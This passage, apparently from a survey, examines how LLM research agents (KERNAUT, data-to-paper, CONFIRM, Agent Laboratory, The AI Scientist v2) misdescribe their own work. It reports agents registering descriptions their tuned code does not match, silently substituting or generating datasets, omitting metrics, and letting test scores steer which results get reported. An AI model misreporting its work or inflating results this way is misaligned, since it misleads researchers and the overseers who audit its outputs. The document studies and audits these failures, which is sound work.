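The left side is the model's variance for the weighted sum c₁f(x₁) + … + cₙf(xₙ), so it cannot be negative. Testing a program on sample inputs cannot show that this condition holds for all inputs. The agent therefore writes only a component, and a trusted program called the interpreter assembles the kernel by a rule that preserves validity. Suwandi and colleagues call each combination of component and rule a construction contract.

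| Contract | What the agent writes | What the interpreter builds |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | A function φ that turns an input into a list of numbers | The inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) |
| Spectral | Frequencies and weights | A sum of cosines of x − y, with the weights squared |
| Pullback | A transformation T of the inputs | A standard kernel applied to T(x) and T(y) |
| Closure | A tree of kernels that are already valid | Their sums, products and non-negative multiples |

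With a feature map, for example, the double sum equals the squared length of Σ cᵢφ(xᵢ), so it cannot be negative whatever φ computes. The guarantee assumes that φ depends only on its own input and the parameters. A backend checks for violations by inspecting the source code and running tests.

The backend also tunes the parameters the agent exposes. It scores the agent's starting values and up to 63 other settings, spread over ranges the agent declares, and freezes the best. At the end of a search, the system selects one frozen program by validation error.

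As with BoxLM, this freedom rules out ABCD's method of attaching a prepared phrase to each part of a model. The contract itself supports a few statements, such as "this kernel is an inner product of features", but none about trends or cycles. But the freedom also lets the search find better models. Suwandi and colleagues ran a second version of the search with the agents restricted to the closure contract. The unrestricted search won 11 of 12 paired comparisons against it on an optimisation benchmark and had about 8% lower test error.

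### What the agent registers

The registration has 14 text fields, including the kernel's mathematical form, an argument that it is valid, the closest known kernel, the expected behaviour, and a test that would disconfirm the proposal. The backend rejects a registration with a missing field but does not check whether the text is true. It uses two of the fields to file the program in an archive and stores the rest for researchers to read.

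The agent registers its expectations before it sees the program's score, so it cannot adjust them to fit the result. The registration is therefore a useful record of what the agent intended. A reader who uses it as a description of the fitted model has to assume that the code implements the description and that tuning preserves the behaviour.

The first assumption can fail in other systems too. In the closest earlier work, *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Yun, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a kernel's formula and a second call converts it to code. The software checks that the code runs and that it gives a valid table of kernel values on random inputs, but neither check compares the code with the formula. In later rounds the model is given earlier formulas without their code, so it could build on a formula that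 the code never implemented.

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Comprehensive Exploration in LLM-Based Automatic Heuristic Design*, warn that a description written before the code may have little to do with it. Their system, which designs rules for solving optimisation problems, therefore uses a second call to the language model to describe the code after it is written. This would help in KERNAUT, but the description would still come before tuning.

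A stress test by Suwandi and colleagues shows that a kernel program can be wrong even when the argument for its validity is correct. They asked language models for 40 complete kernel programs, without contracts, and required a proof sketch of validity before each one. On random inputs, 37 programs passed, but 8 of those failed a broader set of tests. Most of the failures were coding errors that followed a correct argument, such as a parameter list with room for only two input dimensions. Two earlier batches without proof sketches had done worse, with 12 failures among 35 programs and 18 among 31.

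### The annual cycle that was a slow trend

The forecasting task shows how a successful model can come with a wrong description. Agents designed kernels for monthly records of greenhouse gases, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over each record. The carbon dioxide record has 569 months, so a year is 12/569, or 0.021, of the record, and a yearly cycle has a frequency of about 47 cycles per record. The nitrous oxide record has 304 months, so a year is 0.039 of the record and the frequency is about 25 cycles per record.

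The selected kernel is called "residual period-bank + poly". In its registration, the agent described an annual cycle, but it had used the annual period, about 0.03 of the record, as a frequency. After tuning, the kernel was

k(t, t′) = M(t, t′) + 0.015625 + Σₘ Σⱼ vⱼ cos(2π fₘⱼ (t − t′))

fₘⱼ = m × (0.02844 + (j − 4) × 0.0018)

Here M is a Matérn kernel, a standard kernel for smooth curves, and the vⱼ are weights. With m running from 1 to 4 and j from 0 to 8, there are 36 cosines. Their frequencies range from 0.021 (m = 1, j = 0) to 0.143 (m = 4, j = 8), so their periods are about 7 to 47 times the length of the record. On the carbon dioxide record, even the fastest cosine would take more than 300 years to complete a cycle.

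The correlations confirm that the component is a slow trend rather than a yearly cycle. A yearly cycle would make months a year apart more strongly correlated than months half a year apart. In this kernel, none of the 36 cosines completes even half a cycle within the record, so each falls steadily as two months move further apart. Together they give the first and last months of the record a correlation of 0.88.

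The "poly" in the name is also misleading, because it refers to a feature that returns the same number for every month and adds the constant 0.015625. When Suwandi and colleagues split one forecast into its parts, this constant was negligible, the Matérn kernel supplied most of the curvature, and the cosines added a nearly straight drift.

Despite this, the kernel forecast well, ranking first among 58 frozen kernels on two chlorofluorocarbon records that the search had never used. As in CAAFE and BoxLM, an error in the text does not affect the score. Tuning may also fail to correct the error, because the tuner stays within the ranges that the agent declared.

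Programs that use the spectral contract also risk unit errors. KERNAUT prompts agents for frequencies in cycles, but its interpreter computes cos(ω(x − y)) without the factor 2π. If an agent enters 1 to mean one cycle per record, the period is about 6.3 records. Suwandi and colleagues note that the scores are still right, but a registered period can be wrong by a factor of 2π. The selected forecasting kernel avoids the problem because its own code includes 2π, but six of the nine programs accepted in that search used the spectral contract.

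### Features that tuning switched off

On the optimisation benchmark, one search selected a kernel called dual warp–fold (DWF). It replaces each input u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with two numbers and applies a Matérn kernel to the result:

warp(u) = (1 − e^(−λu)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

fold(u) = (1/π) arcsin(sin(πνu))

The warp stretches one end of the scale and compresses the other. The fold is a zigzag, which gives the same value to points on opposite sides of a peak. (A third parameter, which scales the fold, stayed close to its starting effect.)

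The agent expected periodicity at several scales and sensitivity near the boundaries. It started with λ = 2 and ν = 1.5, which tuning changed to 0.215 and 0.975. Tuning reduced the warp's largest shift of any input from 0.24 to 0.027. The zigzag initially peaks at u = 0.33 and falls to a trough at u = 1, but after tuning it is a single tent that peaks at u = 0.513 and does not repeat.

The agent had also declared a tuning field for the Matérn kernel's lengthscale, but the field did not control the kernel, so the lengthscale stayed at 0.5 in every trial. A report that listed the lengthscale as tuned, based on this declaration, would have made a false procedure claim.

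Even the report that Suwandi and colleagues checked needs careful reading, because it describes values at mirrored points as "encouraged but not forced to agree". The inputs 0.2 and 0.825 are mirror images under the fold, and DWF gives the values there a correlation of 0.39, the same as a plain Matérn kernel with the same lengthscale. The fold lowers the correlation between other points, such as 0.2 and 0.513, from 0.75 to 0.59, so it favours mirrored points only relative to other pairs. This may still be useful, since DWF predicted better than the Matérn kernel on 16 of the 20 most symmetric tasks in a wider test. But the description better fits a variant that the researchers made by adding separate warp and fold kernels, which gives the mirrored pair a correlation of about 0.70.

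In a kernel for enzyme reactions, the misleading terms are in the code itself. The kernel has seven inputs, including temperature, acidity (pH) and the concentration of the substrate, the substance on which the enzyme acts. For temperature, the agent included the Arrhenius formula, a standard description of how reactions speed up with heat. The tuned feature is

0.0864 × exp(−34,650 / (8.314 T))

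where T is the temperature in kelvin. At 368 K, the highest temperature in the task, the exponential is 0.000012 and the feature is about 0.000001. Its entire range is about a millionth, whereas the main substrate feature has a range of about 0.75. Tuning had raised the number in the exponent from the agent's 20,000. Even with 20,000, however, the exponential never exceeds 0.0015, so the feature would have needed a weight of several hundred to rival the substrate.

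The pH feature is also weak, with a range below 0.02. Someone who read only the source code could faithfully report that the program contains temperature and pH terms, but "the model accounts for temperature" would be a false model claim.

### Probing a frozen kernel

Suwandi and colleagues used coordinate sweeps to find out which inputs matter. They drew 100 random base points from the range of possible inputs. At each one, they set a single input first to 0 and then to some value v, with the other inputs fixed, and calculated the correlation between the two resulting points:

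k(x, x′) / √(k(x, x) k(x′, x′))

A correlation near 1 means that changing this input alone has little effect on how the kernel relates the points. For temperature in the kernel above, the correlation was 1.000000 at every base point. Suwandi and colleagues say the sweeps show little sensitivity but do not prove invariance.

One reason is that a sweep changes only one input at a time. Methods of this kind cannot account for interactions between inputs, according to *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025). Moving one input at a time from a central point also leaves over 99.75% of a ten-dimensional space unexplored, according to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017). A sweep from 100 random base points is much better than a sweep from one, but the points would still all miss an effect confined to 1% of the input space with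 probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The formula can also hide an effect, because dividing by the square root removes any change in variance. For the kernel (1 + t)(1 + t′), the correlation is 1 for every pair of times between 0 and 1, but the typical size of the curve doubles from t = 0 to t = 1.

This matters for a second enzyme kernel, written by GPT-6 Astra, which multiplies its main features by factors for enzyme loading, temperature and pH. Suwandi and colleagues conclude from the sweeps that this kernel barely depends on pH. But a pH factor that scaled all the main features equally would leave their correlations unchanged while changing the expected size of the reaction rate. Printing k(x, x) at several pH values would help show whether the kernel depends on pH.

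The first enzyme kernel does not have this problem because its variance is the same everywhere. Its formula also supports a stronger statement than the sweeps do, because temperature appears in only one of the nine transformed coordinates, so it cannot move a point by more than about a millionth, whatever the other inputs are.

Sweeps also describe the kernel before it is fitted to a user's data, so they do not show how much each input affects the final predictions. Tuned parameters do not reliably show this either. A common method, automatic relevance determination, gives each input its own lengthscale and treats inputs with short lengthscales as important. *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017) argues that this method is unsuitable for selecting variables, and instead measures how the fitted model's predictions change with each input.

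### The cost of checking

A KERNAUT search takes about 30 minutes and 100 calls to a language model, and the automatic validity check takes about 3 seconds per program. The researchers checked the descriptions by hand. For each report, they condensed the registration, compared every claim with the frozen program, and explained what tuning had changed. They do not report how many hours this took.

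The researchers published five such reports, covering DWF, the forecasting kernel, the two enzyme kernels and one kernel for blood glucose. The optimisation searches alone produced 160 scored programs, of which only DWF has a report. In at least two of the five cases, the agent's registered expectations did not match the tuned kernel. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, especially since the researchers chose their headline results.

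Some of the checking could be automatic. Agents already describe a test that would disconfirm their proposal when they register it, but the backend only stores the text. If agents had to submit the test as code, the backend could run it after tuning. For the forecasting kernel, the test could have compared the cosines' correlations at 12 and 6 months. The correlation is lower at 12 months, so the claim of an annual cycle would have failed the test before anyone read it.

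## data-to-paper and CONFIRM: limits on what the writing model may report

KERNAUT's backend stores an agent's description without testing it. In data-to-paper and CONFIRM, a language model also writes the text, but a program can reject parts of it. data-to-paper checks where each number came from. CONFIRM, a system for brain-imaging research, applies fixed rules to decide whether the model may report a finding.

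### How data-to-paper builds a paper

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns a dataset and its written description into a complete research paper. Over 17 steps, the language model explores the data, searches the literature, settles on a hypothesis, plans the tests, writes the analysis code, designs tables and writes the paper section by section. Each step is a separate conversation in which the model receives only the earlier outputs it needs. This reduces the risk that it mixes in irrelevant material, and the program can identify exactly which tables the model had when it wrote the results.

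Before running the analysis code, the program confirms that all required sections are present. During the run, it catches errors and warnings, and modified versions of the statistics packages block unsafe functions. Afterwards, it confirms that the output files exist and contain the requested information. If a check fails, the program sends the model a description of the problem and a request for a correction.

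The model then reviews its own code and output. In one run, it added confounders to the analysis after its review showed that the analysis did not adequately account for them. Confounders are factors related to both the supposed cause and the outcome, and they can create a misleading association between the two.

For the results section, the model receives the tables with a label on every number. It must write each number as a hyperlink to the matching label, and the program rejects the text if a link is missing or wrong. If the model needs a number that is not in the tables, such as an odds ratio derived from a regression coefficient, it writes a formula and an explanation. The program evaluates the formula and prints it in an appendix.

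The model also has instructions to write "[unknown]" for any missing value. If the program finds this placeholder, it aborts the run, which ensures that nobody receives a paper with a gap in its results. Driverless AI, by contrast, prints "unavailable" and finishes the report.

A reader of the finished paper can trace a number to its table, then to the output file behind the table, and then to the lines of code that produced the file.

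### Error rates on simple and harder tasks

The researchers read every paper and checked its analysis by hand. In the journal version, Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony (2024) report these results for runs without human help:

| Task | Papers | Papers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Health survey, model chooses the goal | 5 | 1 |
| Twitter links between members of Congress, model chooses the goal | 5 | 1 |
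| Infections among healthcare workers, model chooses the goal | 4 | 4 |
| Effects of a policy change in newborn care, goal given | 10 | 2 |
| Predicting breathing-tube depth in children, few models to compare | 10 per goal | 10–20% |
| The same prediction task, full range of models | 10 | 90% |

The system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the error rates reflect models of that time. Comparing the last two rows is more informative than any single rate, because their goals were almost identical except for the number of models to compare. The broader task also needed more rounds of code correction, and Ifargan and colleagues suggest treating a high number of rounds as a warning that a task is too hard.

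Most of the serious errors were in the analysis or its interpretation. In the infection study, the code merged two files incorrectly or combined time intervals in a way that distorted the data. In one health-survey paper, the analysis was sound but the conclusions went further than it supported. However, in all ten papers on the health survey and Congress, the tables correctly showed what the code computed.

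Human comments helped a great deal. About 15 short comments were enough to get a sound paper from the infection data, and a few per run gave correct papers on the full breathing-tube task. The researchers added the number links after the unaided runs, so the error rates from those runs do not measure how well tracing works.

### What a traced number proves

Suppose a health survey compares heart disease in physically active and inactive people. The odds ratio is 0.69 among people without diabetes and 0.88 among people with diabetes. The model writes:

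"Among people with diabetes, exercise makes heart disease 31% less likely."

The 31% figure is for people without diabetes, but the sentence passes the checks on its number. The 31% links to the formula 1 − 0.69, the 0.69 links to a table cell containing the odds ratio the code computed, and the subtraction is correct.

Changing the group alone would not fix the sentence. An odds ratio of 0.69 means 31% lower odds, not a 31% lower probability. If 20% of inactive people have heart disease, their odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 0.69 gives odds of 0.1725, or a probability of 14.7%, which is about 26% lower. The word "makes" also turns an association into a causal claim, although people with heart disease may exercise less because they are ill.

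A reader who follows the link will see the row heading, so the wrong group is easy to spot. The link helps less with the errors about the odds and the causal claim, because spotting them takes some knowledge of statistics. The tags in *ScientistOne* (2026), which link numbers to log lines, have the same limitation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that misattributed numbers are common in agent-written papers.

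Newer models still copy numbers correctly but misstate what they measure. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked agents for figures from company filings, then checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it meant what the agent said. When asked how many shares of a games company the Point72 investment group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

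Across all questions, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed the check on the number itself for 95% to 99% of claims. Among the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% passed this one but failed on meaning, including correct calculations from the wrong inputs. The share is 54% to 72% excluding calculations whose only fault was a result that differed from the reference answer.

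Checking meaning automatically takes much more work than checking a link. Zhu and colleagues wrote 216 rules for deriving the correct answers from filings, and 194 of these were choices they could reasonably have made differently. Fixing bugs in their scoring program raised Claude's pass rate on meaning from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to its answers. An easier improvement for data-to-paper would be to print the row and column headings next to each linked number, so that "no diabetes" appears beside the 31%.

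### CONFIRM's locked plan and five gates

data-to-paper still lets the model decide which results are worth reporting. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, give that decision to code. Their system tests claims about brain scans, for example that the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, is smaller in people with dementia.

The language model first turns the question into a plan. For the hippocampus, the plan names the two groups and predicts a smaller volume in the dementia group. It adjusts for age, sex, head size, scan site and scanner. It declares one comparison, names one dataset for the main test and another for replication, and fixes the thresholds for passing.

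Before reading any outcome data, the system locks the plan and computes a hash, a short string that would reveal any later edit. Ordinary code then runs the analysis. The model receives the results only to write a summary, and a program discards any value in the summary that differs from the record.

Five fixed rules, called gates, decide whether the system may report the claim:

| Gate | Default requirement |
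|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | The result is still significant after correction for every recorded test |
| Measured confounds | The analysis adjusts for any site, scanner, field-strength or software difference associated with the predictor |
| Power | The design has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect chosen in advance |
| Analytic stability | At least 60% of alternative analyses agree |
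| Independent replication | Each replication dataset shows a significant effect (p < 0.05) in the predicted direction |

For a claim about a single brain measure, the multiplicity gate applies a Bonferroni correction, as CriticAL does, dividing the 0.05 cutoff by the number of tests. For that number, it uses the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, the tests in the agent's log and the measures the code fitted. In the retailer example, the log contained twenty tests, so the cutoff would be 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, and the promotion result (p = 0.03) would fail. The gate also fails a claim whose search history is unknown, but it cannot count tests that someone ran elsewhere and never recorded.

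The confound gate deals with a common problem in brain imaging. If one hospital scanned most of the patients and another most of the healthy volunteers, a difference between scanners can look like an effect of the disease. The gate tests each of the four technical variables for an association with the predictor, and fails the claim if the analysis leaves out an associated variable.

The power gate's default effect is a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between groups. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 175 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The plan can specify a different effect based on earlier research, but no claim in the benchmark had an established value, so all used the default.

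The stability gate runs 24 versions of the analysis for a single brain measure. The versions cover every combination of including or omitting head size, including or omitting site, three ways of handling outliers and two kinds of regression. At least 15 must give a significant result in the predicted direction. This can penalise a careful analysis, because half of the versions omit site. A real effect that appears only after adjusting for site can meet the criterion in at most 12 versions, so it will fail the gate unless the plan specifies a different set of versions.

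Researchers choose one of three reporting standards before they see any results. CONFIRM-Screen requires the multiplicity and confound gates, CONFIRM-Replicate adds replication, and CONFIRM-Full requires all five gates.

### The comparison with language-model judges

Wei and colleagues built NeuroClaimBench, a set of 489 claims with locked plans and data. It includes 150 controls, each with a deliberate flaw that should stop a system from reporting it:

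- 42 compare groups scanned mostly at different sites.
- 42 select a significant result from many tests without correction.
- 42 use randomly shuffled diagnoses.
- 21 have too few participants.
- 3 have an effect that fails to replicate.

The researchers labelled other claims by whether published studies support them. Language models assessed the evidence, and experts finalised the labels. The main comparison used 31 supported and 15 unsupported claims about single brain measures, along with the controls.

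The four comparison methods were a filter that accepts a finding if p < 0.05 in every dataset, a fixed rule adapted from a system called VERITAS, a single GPT-5.5 judge, and a panel of three GPT-5.5 reviewers adapted from an agent called NeuroClaw. All four received the same evidence as CONFIRM, including how strongly site was associated with the predictor.

| Method | Flawed controls accepted | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
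|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| Significance filter | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Single GPT-5.5 judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 panel | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM-Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM-Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM-Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

The language-model judges failed mainly on site confounding. The panel accepted about 33 of the 42 site-confounded controls, even though its prompts included the evidence of the confound. It accepted only about one control of any other kind.

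Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between what models can detect and what they act on. They gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed, and one source supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample size. All six models almost always identified the flaw when they reviewed that interval alone. In the discussion, impossible statistics increased that source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

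Telling the models exactly which checks to perform did not solve the problem. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 relied much less on the impossible statistics but also less on valid ones, and some other models relied more on the impossible ones. These models and the GPT-5.5 judge in the CONFIRM study are older, so newer models may do better.

CONFIRM's near-perfect record on the controls mostly shows that the code works as intended, because Wei and colleagues designed each control to violate a requirement that the gates enforce. On claims from the literature, CONFIRM-Full and the GPT-5.5 panel had identical scores. CONFIRM's highest recovery, 61%, came from the Screen version, which also accepted 40% of the unsupported claims. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for CONFIRM-Full's 48% runs from 30% to 67%.

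The confound gate accounts for most of the advantage on controls. When Wei and colleagues removed it from CONFIRM-Full, the share of controls accepted rose by 24 percentage points. Removing any other gate raised it by at most 2 points. Adding only the confound gate to the GPT-5.5 panel would have reduced its acceptance of controls from 23% to about 1%. On this benchmark, one coded check would have prevented nearly all of the panel's mistakes on controls, and the model could still have made the rest of the decision.

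### The cost of withholding findings

When Wei and colleagues included claims about patterns across the brain, CONFIRM-Full withheld 30 of 51 literature-supported claims (59%). Of those 30, 87% failed the replication gate and 73% failed the multiplicity gate. Wei and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's datasets do not support these published effects when the analysis is fixed in advance, which would mean CONFIRM was right to withhold the claims.

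Some of the withheld effects may still be real, because a study with low statistical power will often fail to replicate a true effect. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) uses essentially the same definition of replication, a significant result in the same direction, and notes that replication in this sense is closely related to power.

Only 20% of the withheld supported claims failed CONFIRM's power gate, but the replication datasets for the rest may still have been too small to detect a true effect. The gate checks power for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and the true effect may be smaller. If it is 0.1 and the dataset has 175 people per group, enough to detect 0.3 with 80% power, the replication will miss a significant result in the right direction about 85% of the time. Requiring 80% power for an effect of 0.1 would make a failed replication more informative,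 but when Wei and colleagues tried this, CONFIRM-Full accepted only 14% of supported claims instead of 41%.

Requiring a finding to meet a fixed cutoff in both datasets can also waste evidence. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* (2024) points out that if a finding just missed significance in the original study, it fails this rule however convincing the replication is. With one planned test, p-values of 0.06 and 0.0001 would fail, while 0.04 and 0.04 would pass, although the first pair is stronger evidence overall.

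Without the replication gate, CONFIRM-Full would accept about four more of the 51 supported claims, but also about five more of the 19 unsupported ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the reader's purpose. A laboratory choosing what to study next may tolerate more false leads than a doctor reading a report on a treatment.

Claims that passed every gate often failed when retested. Wei and colleagues reran the gates on new data for 65 claims that CONFIRM-Full had confirmed and 144 that it had withheld. Only 25% of the confirmed claims passed all five gates, compared with 3% of the withheld ones. Another 22 confirmed claims failed only the power gate, so 58% of the confirmed claims passed the other four. "Confirmed" therefore faithfully describes the result of the first analysis, but readers could easily take it to mean that the finding is settled.

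Withholding claims can also create a new omission if a report prints only those that pass. CONFIRM records every gate result and gives a reason for each withheld claim, such as "under_powered" or "non_replicated". A report could list the withheld claims and reasons in an appendix, which would also help readers avoid mistaking "not confirmed" for "false".

### Revising a claim after it fails

CONFIRM can use a failed gate to suggest a better analysis. One example claim was that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The researchers had processed the scans with four versions of the same software, and the version was associated with age. The claim failed the confound gate because the analysis omitted the software version. The language model proposed adding it, and the revised claim passed every gate and held up on new data.

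Repeated revision carries the same risk as running many tests and reporting one, so CONFIRM counts every revision it tries and makes the significance cutoff stricter. It also forbids changes to the predictor, the predicted direction, the datasets or the thresholds. From 215 withheld claims, the search produced 70 revisions that passed all the gates. Of the revisions tested on new data, 17% passed again. This was about twice the rate for revisions made without the gate's diagnosis, but a report that presented all 70 as established would still be badly misleading. CONFIRM labels them exploratory until they pass on new data.

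### Requirements that code can test

The confound gate examines only four technical variables, and head movement is not one of them. Movement can distort brain scans, and children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) tend to move more in the scanner. A plan that ignored movement could pass the gate and produce a false effect, which could replicate if the children with ADHD in the second dataset also moved more. Programmers could add a check for movement where it was recorded, but no check can adjust for a confounder that nobody measured.

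Wei and colleagues suggest extending the approach to other fields, with checks for differences between laboratory batches in genomics or for selection bias in epidemiology. Experts in each field would first have to write their requirements as rules precise enough for a program to apply, which is fairly easy for "adjust for scan site if it differs between the groups" but much harder for "choose an outcome that measures what patients care about".

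CONFIRM checks the numbers and labels in the summary against the record, but the published checks do not cover every inference the model might write. If a confirmed result shows that a brain region is smaller in people with a disease, the model could still write that the disease causes the region to shrink.

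## Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2: experiments on undisclosed choices

CONFIRM locks the datasets, the comparison and the thresholds before it reads any outcome data. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 leave such choices to language models. Given a research task, each system plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper. Readers of the paper learn which datasets and measures the system used, but usually not which ones it passed over or how it chose. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) designed four experiments to check the systems for poorly chosen benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), leakage of test data, selective use of metrics, and selection of results by their test scores.

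### An invented task

Language models' training data covers most public benchmarks, so a system that does well on a familiar dataset may have memorised it, and a system that picks the dataset may do so because it is popular. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the sequence is accepted. Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the data, they could set the difficulty, corrupt a known share of the labels, and calculate the best achievable score.

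They ran both systems on their default language models, except that they used OpenAI's o3-mini for writing code in The AI Scientist v2 because Anthropic was retiring the default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results therefore describe the systems as they were in 2025.

### Choosing benchmarks and metrics

For the benchmark experiment, the researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave each a random five-letter code, and shuffled the list for every run. The system had to pick four datasets. It saw each one's code and a "best previous accuracy", which the researchers had set higher for easier datasets.

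Agent Laboratory made a selection in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets on the list. Choosing four of the 20 datasets at random would do this about once in 4,845 runs. Removing the previous scores hardly changed the rate (79.6%). The list order was random, so this did not favour easy datasets. But the task also asked for a justification of the choice, and any justification based on the datasets' characteristics would probably have been unfaithful. Detecting this takes many runs with shuffled lists, because a single run's log cannot show that the choice depends on position.

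The AI Scientist v2, by contrast, chose 47.1% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it saw the previous scores, and 18.0% when it did not. These percentages cover only the research plans that named any benchmarks, which were 350 of 1,000 with the scores and 308 of 1,000 without them.

The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks because, without the scores, the system could not tell easy datasets from hard ones, so an even spread was the only likely result. The system was also told to explain how the benchmarks suited its "algorithm's strengths", which comes close to encouraging a favourable choice. Easy datasets, however, came with higher scores to beat. Whatever the reason for the choice, a paper that reports high accuracy on four easy datasets should mention the sixteen others.

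The metric experiment needed two measures that were equally reasonable but could disagree. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) is

SWA = Σᵢ sᵢ cᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the number of different shapes in sequence i, and cᵢ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. A sequence with four shapes counts four times as much as a sequence with one. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) does the same with colours. The researchers then mislabelled 30% of the test sequences that contained all four shapes, which hurts SWA more, or 30% of those with all four colours, which hurts CWA more. With the colour corruption, for example, a simple classifier scored 66.6% on SWA and 61.6% on CWA.

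A system that selects metrics to make its results look better would report only the higher one. The researchers also varied which metric the prompt listed first and ran each combination ten times.

| Listed first | Lower metric | Agent Laboratory reported | The AI Scientist v2 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | SWA | SWA only, 100% | Both 50%, SWA only 20%, neither 30% |
| SWA | CWA | SWA only, 100% | Both 40%, neither 60% |
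| CWA | SWA | Both, 100% | Both 60%, neither 40% |
| CWA | CWA | Both 70%, SWA only 30% | Both 70%, neither 30% |

Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended on their order in the prompt. With SWA first, it reported SWA alone in all 20 runs, although SWA was the less favorable metric in ten of them. In the other ten, omitting CWA made the method look better, but the system omitted it only because of the order. With CWA first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs and SWA alone in three. SWA was the more favorable metric in those three, but they are too few to establish a preference for higher scores.

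The AI Scientist v2 left out both metrics in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead, such as the F1 score, training loss or measures of its own. The prompt's wording, "metrics like" the two weighted accuracies, allowed some flexibility, but the prompt also required final test results on the metrics provided. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system, but readers cannot compare the method with the stated baseline if the paper omits both metrics.

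### A ceiling that exposed substituted data

To detect leakage, the researchers set a limit that no honest method could beat by much. They took 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test sequences and flipped a random 20% or 30% of the labels, either in all three sets or only in the validation and test sets. If a classifier has accuracy a on the true labels and ε is the share of flipped labels, its expected accuracy on the corrupted labels is

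a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

A perfect classifier has a = 1, so it scores 1 − ε, which is 80% or 70% here. The systems received this ceiling as the best previous score, with no information about the noise. A result far above it would mean that the method had learned from the test labels or that the system had not used the provided test set.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling in one of 20 runs, reporting 71.0% where the ceiling was 70%. The AI Scientist v2 did so in five of 20. It reported 80.3% and two scores of 100% where the ceiling was 80%, and 97.5% and 100% where it was 70%. The researchers found no leakage in any run. The systems had instead used only part of the supplied data or generated their own.

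Agent Laboratory's paper and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers did not disclose the benchmark substitution. A score of 100% on a task where the previous best was 80% looks like a breakthrough. A checker who compared the score with the results file would accept it, because the code did produce 100%. The error is in the description of the procedure, which attributes the score to the supplied benchmark.

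The ceiling detects only substitutions that raise the score. In another run, Agent Laboratory scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling, on a synthetic dataset that it had generated and again did not disclose in the paper. The reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. Scores slightly above the ceiling are also hard to interpret. On a random subset of 1,000 test sequences, a perfect classifier's score would have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000), or 1.4 points, so a score of 71.0% could be luck. Failing to disclose the subset would still be a problem.

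### Swapping the test scores

Both systems run several experiments and use a language model to decide which one to develop further or report. That model can see the test results. If it uses them to choose, the reported test score is inflated for the same reason that the winning validation score in an AutoML search is inflated.

Luo and colleagues tested whether test scores influence the selection of experiments. For each of 20 projects, they collected five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They then reversed the order of the test scores, giving the best candidate the worst score and vice versa, but left the training and validation scores unchanged. A selector that ignored test results would make the same choice as before.

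| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices, ten per project. Choices about the same project are not independent, so the published p-values are too small. The change in The AI Scientist v2 is still hard to dismiss, since the system never picked the worst candidate before the swap and picked it about half the time afterwards.

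The experiment shows that test scores affect the choice, but it does not measure how much they inflate the results of an ordinary run. Candidates that do well in validation usually do well on the test too, so the same candidate often scores best on both. Developers could prevent any inflation by withholding test scores until the choice is final.

### Auditing with and without the logs

The researchers then tested whether an automated auditor could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project twice, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

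| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

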